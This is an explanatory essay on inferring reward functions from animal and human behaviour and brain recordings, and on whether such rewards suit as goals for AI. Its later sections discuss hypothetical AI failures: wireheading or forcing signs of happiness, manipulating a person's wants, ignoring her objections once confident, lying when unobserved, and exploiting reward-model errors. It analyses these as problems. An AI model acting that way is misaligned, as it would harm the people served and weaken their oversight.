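*NeuRL* (Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues, 2022) did use neural recordings, but from an area that helps to plan movements. Rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration, then let go within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. The model divided each trial into 0.2-second steps, and at each step the rat could hold on or let go. The program worked out a reward for each choice at each step from when each rat let go. It then learned to predict those rewards from the firing of about 30 neurons and the time since the trial began.

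The program correctly predicted the exact step at which the rat let go in 36 per cent of unseen trials for one rat and 44 per cent for the other. A neural network that predicted the action directly from the same information did so in 21 and 34 per cent. Inferring the reward first therefore helped, probably because it made the program take later steps into account.

The program also predicted the effect of silencing some of these neurons. When it set the activity of 60 per cent of the neurons in one pathway to zero around the time of the vibration, the simulated rats let go later. Silencing them earlier, while the rats were waiting, made no difference. Kalweit and colleagues then inhibited the same pathway with light in four other rats and saw the same pattern, although the reaction times differed.

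These are good results for predicting movement from brain activity, but they don't show that the neurons represent reward. The inferred reward reproduced each rat's timing exactly, but under the softmax rule some reward function always can. In this task the inferred reward is largely a record of when the rat tended to let go, so neurons that prepare the paw to move could predict it even if they carried no information about how much the rat likes sugar water. The researchers didn't compare the inferred reward with dopamine.

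### Monkeys bidding for juice

The closest match so far between dopamine and a value inferred from behaviour comes from a task in which monkeys in effect reported the value themselves. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained two monkeys to bid water for juice. In each trial, a monkey had 1.2 millilitres of water to bid with. A picture showed which of three amounts of juice was on offer, and the monkey moved a lever to set its bid. A computer then made a random bid. If the monkey's bid was at least as high, it got the juice and gave up the amount of water the computer had bid. Otherwise it kept all its water.

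Under these rules, the monkey's best bid is what the juice is worth to it. Suppose it values the juice at 0.7 millilitres of water. If it bids 0.9 and the computer bids 0.8, it gives up 0.8 millilitres for the juice, a loss of 0.1. If it bids 0.5 and the computer bids 0.6, it misses a gain of 0.1. Hill and colleagues could therefore estimate the juice's value from a single trial, whereas ordinary choices would give only an average over many.

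The monkeys bid more for larger amounts of juice, but their bids for the same amount also varied from trial to trial. The dopamine response to the picture came before the bid, and tended to be larger on trials when the monkey went on to bid more. This held within each amount, although for the largest amount the trend was not statistically significant in one monkey. When a monkey made similar bids for different amounts, the researchers found no difference in the dopamine response.

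A program could also predict the bids from the responses of about 20 neurons, accounting for around 60 per cent of the variation. That figure overstates how well dopamine neurons in general predict bids, because the researchers had selected 73 of the 268 neurons whose responses correlated with the bids, and the program used neurons from that group. It predicted less well with neurons drawn from the full set. The monkeys also bid more for larger amounts of juice, so the program may have succeeded partly by distinguishing the amounts. The comparisons within a single amount are better evidence that dopamine reflects how much a monkey wants the juice at that moment.

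These responses were still prediction errors. No juice arrives with the picture, so the error is then $\gamma V(\text{picture}) - V(\text{start})$. If the monkey expects about the same at the start of every trial, any change in the error comes from the picture's value. But bids for the three amounts tended to rise and fall together. If the monkey's expectation at the start had moved with them, much of the change in the error would have cancelled out. The result therefore suggests that this expectation changed more slowly than the bids.

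The method avoids much of the difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, but only for things an animal can bid on in a task it understands. The two monkeys had practised for several years, over tens of thousands of trials. Hill and colleagues point out that even people often misunderstand this kind of auction.

### From prediction errors back to reward

Hill and colleagues could read a value from an error because they kept the monkey's starting expectation fairly constant. In principle, researchers could go further and calculate the reward itself. Rearranging the formula for the prediction error gives

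$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s)$$

So anyone who knows the error $\delta$, the discount factor, and the values before and after an event can calculate how rewarding the event was. The difficulty is obtaining the values.

Suppose researchers had a perfect recording of every prediction error. They would still face the ambiguity of potential shaping. Shaping changes the reward to $r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and lowers the value of each state by $\Phi$, so that $V' = V - \Phi$. Substituting both into the formula for the error gives

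$$\begin{aligned}
\delta' &= r' + \gamma V'(s') - V'(s) \\
&= r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - \gamma\Phi(s') - V(s) + \Phi(s) \\
&= r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = \delta
\end{aligned}$$

Every term in $\Phi$ cancels. The two reward functions produce the same errors, and choices can't distinguish them either.

This remains true while an animal is learning. In the earlier example, a monkey sees a light and then gets juice, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting. The juice is worth 1 to it, and the light's initial value is 0. A second monkey enjoys the light itself, which is worth 0.6 to it, but the juice is worth only 0.4 and getting no juice is worth −0.6. It starts out expecting something bad to follow the light, so the light's initial value is −0.6.

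| Trial | Light's value, first monkey | Light's value, second monkey | Error at the light, both | Error when juice is due, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The two monkeys have the same errors on every trial, so more trials would never help researchers distinguish them. Knowing the light's starting value would let researchers do so. If it was 0, the formula gives a reward of 0 for the light and 1 for the juice, which rules out the second monkey. Researchers could then use the errors and the learning rate to track the values from trial to trial.

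A known starting value serves the same purpose as the economists' known reward for one action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also describes this restriction on rewards. A starting value of zero may be a fair assumption for a light that a laboratory monkey has never seen, although new things can excite dopamine neurons, and animals may expect new things to resemble familiar ones. The assumption is much harder to justify for an adult's everyday choices. For example, the woman who walks to the further café has been drinking coffee for years, and nobody measured what she expected from her first cup.

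The algebra also helps explain how the Harvard simulation could succeed while treating dopamine as a reward. Setting $\Phi = V$ turns the shaped reward into $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is the prediction error. Once an animal's values have settled, its prediction errors are therefore one of the reward functions that explain its behaviour. A simulated learner rewarded with those errors should learn to make the same choices as the animal, even if dopamine is not the reward.

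A machine serving the animal would still go wrong if its goal were to maximize the animal's prediction errors. It would have no reason to deliver juice that the animal fully expected, and it might keep switching on the light after the juice had run out.

### What recordings add

Recordings can still provide information that choices don't, such as the difference in reward between two outcomes of the same situation. For the first monkey in the table, getting the juice is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. For the second, the figures are 0.4 and −0.6, so the difference is 1 for both monkeys. If the experimenter sometimes withholds the juice without warning, and what comes afterwards is equally good either way, this difference appears directly in the prediction errors. The monkey never chooses between these outcomes, so its choices might not reveal the difference.

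With three or more outcomes, recordings can also show the relative sizes of the differences in reward between them. Suppose a small, a medium and a large drink, each arriving at random after the same cue, change a neuron's firing by −2, 0 and +4 spikes per second. If firing is proportional to the error, the step from medium to large is worth twice as much to the animal as the step from small to medium. These comparisons work only within one animal, because the strength of a signal also depends on where the electrode or fibre is and how well the sensor works. A larger response in one person than in another wouldn't show that the first person enjoys her coffee more.

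Dips in firing are also harder to measure than bursts. Hill and colleagues identified dopamine neurons partly by their low resting rate, under ten spikes per second. A neuron that fires five times a second can increase its rate by 20 spikes per second but can't decrease it by more than five, so bad surprises of different sizes may look much the same.

A recording can also help determine whether a reward is positive or negative. Behaviour alone can't rule out an account in which every reward has the wrong sign and the planner reverses it. Researchers have a reason to call dopamine bursts positive, because in the stimulation experiments animals tend to repeat what they did just before one. But a dip doesn't mean the outcome is bad. The monkeys' dopamine activity fell when they saw the picture for the smallest amount of juice, presumably because they had hoped for more and not because they disliked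 juice. To find the sign, researchers need to compare an outcome with getting nothing in the same situation.

Recordings could also help to separate how much someone cares from how strictly she follows her preferences. If a person picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, the difference in value between the two drinks, multiplied by her rationality parameter, $\beta$, is 1. Suppose that unexpected tea also produces a dopamine response two units larger than unexpected coffee does. A week later, she picks tea only 62 per cent of the time, so the product has fallen to about 0.5. If the difference in dopamine is still two units, her preference is probably the same and she is choosing more carelessly. If it has fallen to one unit, she probably cares less which drink she gets. This assumes that the sensor hasn't drifted and that the dopamine response per unit of reward hasn't changed.

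None of this removes the ambiguity of shaping, but a recording of value could. The two monkeys have the same errors but value the light differently, so on the first trial a signal that followed value would stay level in the first monkey when the light came on and drop in the second. Some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex seem to carry such a signal, and D1 cells in the striatum may too. Researchers could put the two recordings on the same scale by comparing how much each changes as the animal learns. They would still have to show that the signal represents all expected future reward, not just the value of the drink on offer.

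### Fitting behaviour and recordings together

If researchers have both kinds of data, they can look for the reward function that makes the two together most probable:

$$\log P(\text{choices}, \text{recordings} \mid r) = \log P(\text{choices} \mid r) + \log P(\text{recordings} \mid r)$$

The sum is valid only if chance variation in the recordings is unrelated to chance variation in the choices. That is doubtful if dopamine drives some responses directly, as the work on licking in mice suggests. A random dopamine burst would then change both the recording and the behaviour, and the analysis would count that one burst as two pieces of evidence for a larger reward.

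Mineault and colleagues call this approach "underexplored". In their 2024 assessment, they list several obstacles to inferring the brain's reward functions, including the difficulty of identifying a unique one and the shortage of data on rewards that come from within the animal. They recommend adding reward-related neural signals to inverse reinforcement learning, which they think might solve the first problem. The algebra above suggests that recordings of prediction errors won't be enough for that, however good they are. Their proposal for closed-loop experiments, in which researchers intervene in the brain in response to what an animal does, looks more promising. The Harvard stimulation experiment is an example, and it gave much firmer evidence about what dopamine does than any of the correlations did.

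They also say that inverse reinforcement learning works only for problems with a small number of states. The Google Maps model had already handled far more states for driving, but it used a road map and each driver's destination. Researchers have no comparable map of the situations a person meets in a day.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, extended reward inference to interacting animals, estimating separate rewards for leaders and followers from recordings of group foraging. An animal may follow another because it likes company or because it expects the other to find food, so the method includes each animal's predictions of what the others will do. It assumes that these predictions are accurate. The researchers hope the inferred rewards will help explain neural activity, but they report only behavioural results.

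Researchers have combined the auction method with measurements of brain activity in people, using bids for food and film trailers, to look for activity that varies with the value a person has just stated. In the guessing, gambling and foraging games described earlier, the experimenters set the rewards themselves and looked for related signals. Both approaches help show what a signal represents, but neither tests whether a reward function inferred from a person's free choices matches the reward signals in their brain.

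Such a test would need choices and recordings from the same person, and a prediction about a situation that neither had covered. Researchers could fit one reward function to only the woman's café choices, and another to both her choices and her brain responses. They would then wait until the further café closed, and see which function better predicted whether she stopped at the nearer one. If the recordings didn't improve the prediction, a higher correlation with dopamine would be of little use to a machine designed to help her. The main practical obstacle is still measurement, because the fast recordings of dopamine in the human striatum come from patients during surgery, when they can't choose between cafés on a walk.

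## Whether the brain's reward is what people want or value

Suppose researchers knew a woman's exact reward function, including the number her brain gives to a warm room or a friend's approval. According to step 4 of the argument, a machine serving her should pursue that function. This would be reasonable if the numbers also measured something worth having, and the four obvious candidates are what she pursues, what she enjoys, what she endorses on reflection, and what is good for her.

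Her morning coffee probably does well on all four, but a cigarette may not. She might walk through the rain to buy a packet, get little pleasure from it, wish she had quit years ago and harm her lungs. She avoids and dislikes her physiotherapist's exercises, but she thinks she should do them, and they would help her knee. A reward function gives the cigarette and the exercises only one number each, so it can't match all four.

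### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced the pleasure of a reward. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, tested this by watching rats' faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes something sweet and gapes when it tastes something bitter, as a human baby does. If dopamine caused pleasure, rats without it should have stopped licking their lips at sweet tastes.

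*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in their striatum. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats seek and eat more food but didn't increase their signs of pleasure.

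Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking". Wanting, in this sense, is an urge triggered by a cue such as the smell of a bakery. Someone can feel this urge while wishing to eat less bread.

Researchers have even created this urge for something painful. They stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. An observer inferring rewards from this behaviour would assign the rod a high reward.

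These experiments separate two kinds of behaviour, seeking food and reacting to its taste. They don't establish whether a rat that licks its lips feels pleasure, and rats can't report what they feel.

They also don't separate pleasure from reward in the sense of step 2. To compute a prediction error, the brain needs a separate measure of reward, $r$, which could come from the same circuits that make a rat lick its lips. If so, dopamine would cause no pleasure, but the reward function would still describe what the animal likes. The philosopher Patrick Butlin also treats the relationship between pleasure and reward as uncertain in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. A very pleasant life is a very rewarding one if pleasure is the reward, but it might not be if pleasure is only one kind of reward.

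### Blocking dopamine and opioids in people

Unlike rats, people can say how much they enjoy something. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) gave 131 healthy volunteers either amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. Berridge and others link the brain's own opioids to liking. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn sips of chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm, and squeezing harder improved their chances. They rated how much they wanted and liked each reward, while electrodes recorded the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

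Volunteers on either blocker squeezed 7 or 8 per cent less hard to get milk than those on the placebo, but about as hard to be stroked. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, while those on naltrexone smiled less. Neither drug changed people's ratings of how much they wanted or liked the rewards.

The effort results fit Berridge's theory, but the smiling results are weaker than they look. The effect on smiling was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, although a second kind of analysis supported it. The naltrexone group also differed significantly from the placebo group but not from the amisulpride group, so the experiment doesn't firmly show that the two drugs affect pleasure differently. And if people smile less but report the same enjoyment, it isn't clear whether the smiles or the reports measure pleasure.

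A later experiment gave a different pattern. Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, asked 116 people on the same drugs to rate everyday goods such as candles and batteries. Average wanting was 4.5 out of 10 on naltrexone and 4.9 on the placebo, while liking was 5.2 in both groups. Amisulpride had no clear effect on either. So the opioid blocker reduced wanting and left liking alone. Berridge's theory allows opioids to affect both, but the researchers had expected liking to fall as well. (Few people get much pleasure from a battery, so this may have been a poor test of liking.)

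The most direct conflicting evidence comes from *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), in which 27 people listened to music in three sessions, taking levodopa before one, a dopamine blocker before another and a placebo before the third. Levodopa increased both their pleasure and their motivation, and the blocker reduced both. This may be because much of the pleasure of music lies in anticipating what comes next, so a drug that changes anticipation also changes enjoyment.

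The evidence on opioids is mixed too. *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, a 2021 review, finds that most studies link opioids to enjoying and seeking rewards, but it cites at least three in which people enjoyed gentle touch at least as much after taking an opioid blocker. In *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses*, a 2025 study, neither an opioid nor a blocker changed the brain's response to winning money.

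In people, the evidence that dopamine affects how hard someone works for a reward is stronger than the evidence that it has no effect on pleasure. Both kinds of blocker have small effects at doses that are safe for volunteers, so a study may find no change in ratings only because it was too small to detect one.

### Addiction

Robinson and Berridge first applied the distinction between wanting and liking to addiction in 1993. They proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to anything they associate with the drug, and that this can last for years after they stop. On their account, wanting grows whether liking falls or stays the same. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

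People sometimes don't notice what they are pursuing. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons gave a placebo and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. Their choices showed what they were pursuing better than their reports did, but were not a better guide to what they enjoyed.

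Up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. A machine that inferred a patient's rewards only from his behaviour might wrongly conclude that he had come to love gambling, and help him do more of it.

Other researchers explain addiction by withdrawal, habit or ordinary choice, and these explanations differ on what the cigarette is worth to the woman. If she smokes to end the distress of withdrawal, she values the cigarette as relief. If she smokes out of habit, it may be worth nothing to her. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a very good way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. If addiction is a choice like any other, she smokes because it seems worth it to her. Robinson and Berridge agree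 that people with addictions make choices and respond to incentives, but they think the urge distorts how people choose.

People also act against rewards that they expect to find compelling. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, points out that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but they refuse it because of values they have already learned. Some people alter the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone. A machine that aimed only to maximise the original reward function would have a reason to avoid these medicines.

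A defender of step 4 could reply that these people are maximising reward over the long run, since they may lose their health and their friends to an addiction. That is plausible for heroin. A better test would be to offer someone a strong reward signal for life with no later harm. If she refused it, she would be rejecting the signal as a measure of what matters to her.

### Animals that stimulate their own reward circuits

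In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever to send an electric current into their own brains. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill over hurdles and put up with electric shocks to their feet to get strong stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres in the reward system. They may press a lever for it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. In some older experiments, rats chose the current over food even when they starved.

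Food becomes less rewarding as an animal gets full, but brain stimulation meets no bodily need, so there may be nothing to turn the reward off. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice pressed a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons with light, and their pressing didn't decline the way it does with food. But in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026), where every third stimulation came with a shock, some mice soon cut back while others carried on.

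Researchers first assumed that the rats at the lever felt intense pleasure. According to *Seeking motivation and reward*, many changed their minds because the same stimulation makes animals explore, sniff and work harder for other rewards. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that rats that received free stimulation suddenly began to eat, drink or mate. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes pressed a button for more current, but the current also gave them sudden urges to have sex or drink. The electrodes may have caused little pleasure, and the rats may have kept pressing the lever much as a person keeps scratching an itch.

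Researchers have also not settled how the stimulation keeps animals working. The prediction error from juice shrinks as an animal learns to expect it, but direct stimulation of dopamine neurons should add an error that never shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.5, a fixed error of 1 would raise the value of pressing the lever by 0.5 with each press, until the animal was working as hard as it could.

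Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues, in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, found that rats didn't do this. For stimulation of medium strength, they settled at a steady, medium pace, even though each stimulation still released dopamine. The researchers measured behaviour and dopamine together in only two rats, but the steady pace appeared in many more. Other dopamine neurons might fire less to compensate, which would bring the total error back towards zero.

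### Wireheading

AI researchers use "wireheading" to mean obtaining a reward signal by acting on the signal itself. Suppose engineers programmed a machine to maximise the reward signal in a woman's brain. It could find her better coffee and help her see her friends more often. But an electrode might produce a stronger signal at any time of day, and nothing in the machine's objective would favour the coffee.

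Measuring someone's happiness from the outside would not avoid the problem. Byrnes points out in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that an AI rewarded for people's signs of happiness could force them to show those signs, or modify them so that they showed more.

Butlin attributes the difficulty to the source of reward. In textbook reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent a reward, but an animal's brain has to produce its own. On this view, the "agent" in the theory is only part of the brain and the rest of the brain belongs to its environment, so an electrode is as legitimate a source of reward as food.

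Butlin proposes that a set of values is a good target for a machine only if a life that scored highly on them would be good for the person. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an Experience Machine that could give someone any experiences she liked while she lay connected to it. Many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good, and most of their reasons would also apply to a life with an electrode. People who think that only pleasure matters can disagree, but even they have a reason for caution, because the evidence on wanting and liking suggests that the electrode might produce a lifetime of urges with little pleasure.

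One reply is that people don't normally aim at the signal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes how an agent thinks and acts without necessarily making the agent value reward itself. The woman wants coffee, not activity in her midbrain. This is a good reason to doubt that every learner will seek an electrode, but it doesn't solve the problem of a machine instructed to maximise her signal.

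A better instruction is to pursue the outcomes that normally trigger the reward signal. *Two notions of a goal* illustrates the distinction between outcome and signal with ice cream. Eating it is the state a person aims for, and the reward signal it causes is the measure of success. Butlin sees some grounds for optimism in this approach. Given people's inborn rewards, a life with a high score would include good meals, little physical suffering and, if the social rewards require them, real friendships. It might also include knowledge and achievement, since some researchers think that making progress in learning is itself rewarding.

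It is hard to define the outcome being rewarded. If the brain rewards sweetness, a machine could supply saccharin. If the brain rewards a friendly face and a warm voice, a machine could supply an actor or a video. To rule these out, someone has to specify that the outcome is nourishment or a real friend. The reward signal can't determine this, because a convincing fake also triggers it.

An evolutionary standard could count outcomes that helped our ancestors have children, but then a machine should object to contraception. The machine could instead count whatever has usually triggered the signal in the woman's life, but for a smoker that includes cigarettes. Letting the woman decide for herself seems the most attractive answer, but then the machine would be following what she endorses and using the reward function only to suggest options. She can also be wrong about what is good for her,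 and the machine could influence her answer. In practice, the people who build the machine would make many of these decisions unless someone stopped them.

### Evidence about values or a summary of behaviour

An inferred reward has a more modest use as one piece of evidence about what someone values. Butlin lists other kinds of evidence, including desires, beliefs about what is good, and dispositions to take pleasure in things. If a woman buys cigarettes every day but says she wants to quit and hardly enjoys smoking, a machine should detect the conflict before buying her more. It would still need a rule for weighing the evidence, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that behaviour alone can't provide one.

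*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and the common methods for training AI models on human feedback all assume that a reward or utility function represents people's preferences well. On that assumption, a machine can optimise the function as if it were complete.

Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make much weaker claims about their results. They had players touch targets that appeared at random on a screen and vanished after a second. They inferred reward functions from two experienced players, one strong and one weaker, in games where every target was worth one point. They then used those functions to set the points for new players and told them only to score as much as possible. Under some of the new scoring schemes, players touched more targets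 than a control group did.

The method could help the new players without revealing what the experts wanted. If an expert always went for nearby targets first because that was a good strategy, the program would infer that nearby targets were more rewarding, even though every target was worth the same. Rucker and colleagues also mention Albert Bandura's experiments, in which children copied an adult who had attacked an inflatable doll, as a sign that some behaviour may not be reward-seeking. They therefore treat rewards inferred from people "simply as information about behavior". That is enough for coaching someone at a game, where the researchers had already decided what counted as success, but in step 4 the inferred reward is supposed to be the basis for that decision.

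### Byrnes's doubts about inferring rewards

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a new field of reward function design, because researchers know a lot about how to maximise a reward function and very little about which one to give a powerful AI. He thinks the brain's reward function is worth studying for this purpose because it sometimes leads to compassion and respect for social norms. It interests him partly because a thought can trigger it. Someone who learns that a faraway friend is suffering feels bad at once, even if nobody is watching. An AI that loses reward only when its trainers catch it lying has no such reason to avoid a lie they won't discover.

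He is less hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning and the cooperative game built on it. He called this view a "hot take" that he wasn't fully confident in, and gave five possible problems.

The first is finding people inside the machine's model of the world. An analyst who studies café choices decides in advance what the states are. A powerful AI would build its own model from experience, with no part labelled "person" or "what this person wants". Engineers might still find those parts, starting from the words that an AI trained on text learns along with its concepts. In 2023, Byrnes proposed that engineers could locate a concept like human flourishing inside an AI and turn it into a very strong desire, but he has since become more pessimistic about that plan.

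He also worries about a harder version of wireheading, in which a machine that gets its goals from a person changes that person, for example by persuading her to want things that are easy to supply. Its designers could make it judge every plan by what she wants now, so that it gained nothing by changing her. But such a machine might also get in her way when she changed her mind for good reasons, for example if she decided to teach instead of practising law.

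A third concern is that a machine may stop consulting a person once it is confident that it understands her. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot has a reason to defer to the human because it is unsure what she wants. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to her if the robot has understood her and −10 if it hasn't. Asking her first reduces the value by 0.5 but always exposes a bad plan, which the robot then drops for a value of 0. If the robot is 70 per cent sure it has understood her, going ahead is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 6.5, so it asks. If it is 99 per cent sure, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.4, so it goes ahead without asking.

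A machine that is confident it knows what a person wants may ignore her objections. This is harmless if its confidence is justified, but if its model of her is wrong, it will ignore her objections when they matter most. The best solution is to design the machine to stay uncertain about what she wants, which is reasonable because people's needs and goals keep changing. But the designers would have to allow for mistakes in the model that they hadn't thought of.

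Byrnes also expects the AI that worries him most to learn roughly as a brain does, with rewards gradually shaping its desires. He guesses that algorithms compatible with inverse reinforcement learning would be much less powerful, which would give developers a reason not to use them. Engineers could avoid this problem by inferring a reward function first, then using it to train a powerful learner, much as AI companies already do with reward models based on people's comparisons. The learner might then exploit errors in the inferred function, or end up with desires that don't match it.

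Finally, he isn't confident that the risk of superintelligent AI causing human extinction would fall even if a machine learned exactly what a person wanted to do right now and adopted the same goal. That person may want a cigarette, and somebody else may want to take over a country. Supporters can answer that Russell wants machines to learn what people value more broadly, not to copy a passing impulse, and that a machine serving the public could combine the values of many people. A machine that did this reliably might also help people solve the remaining problems. But its designers would first have to decide whose values to include and how to weigh them, and they couldn't settle that by measuring anyone's reward function.
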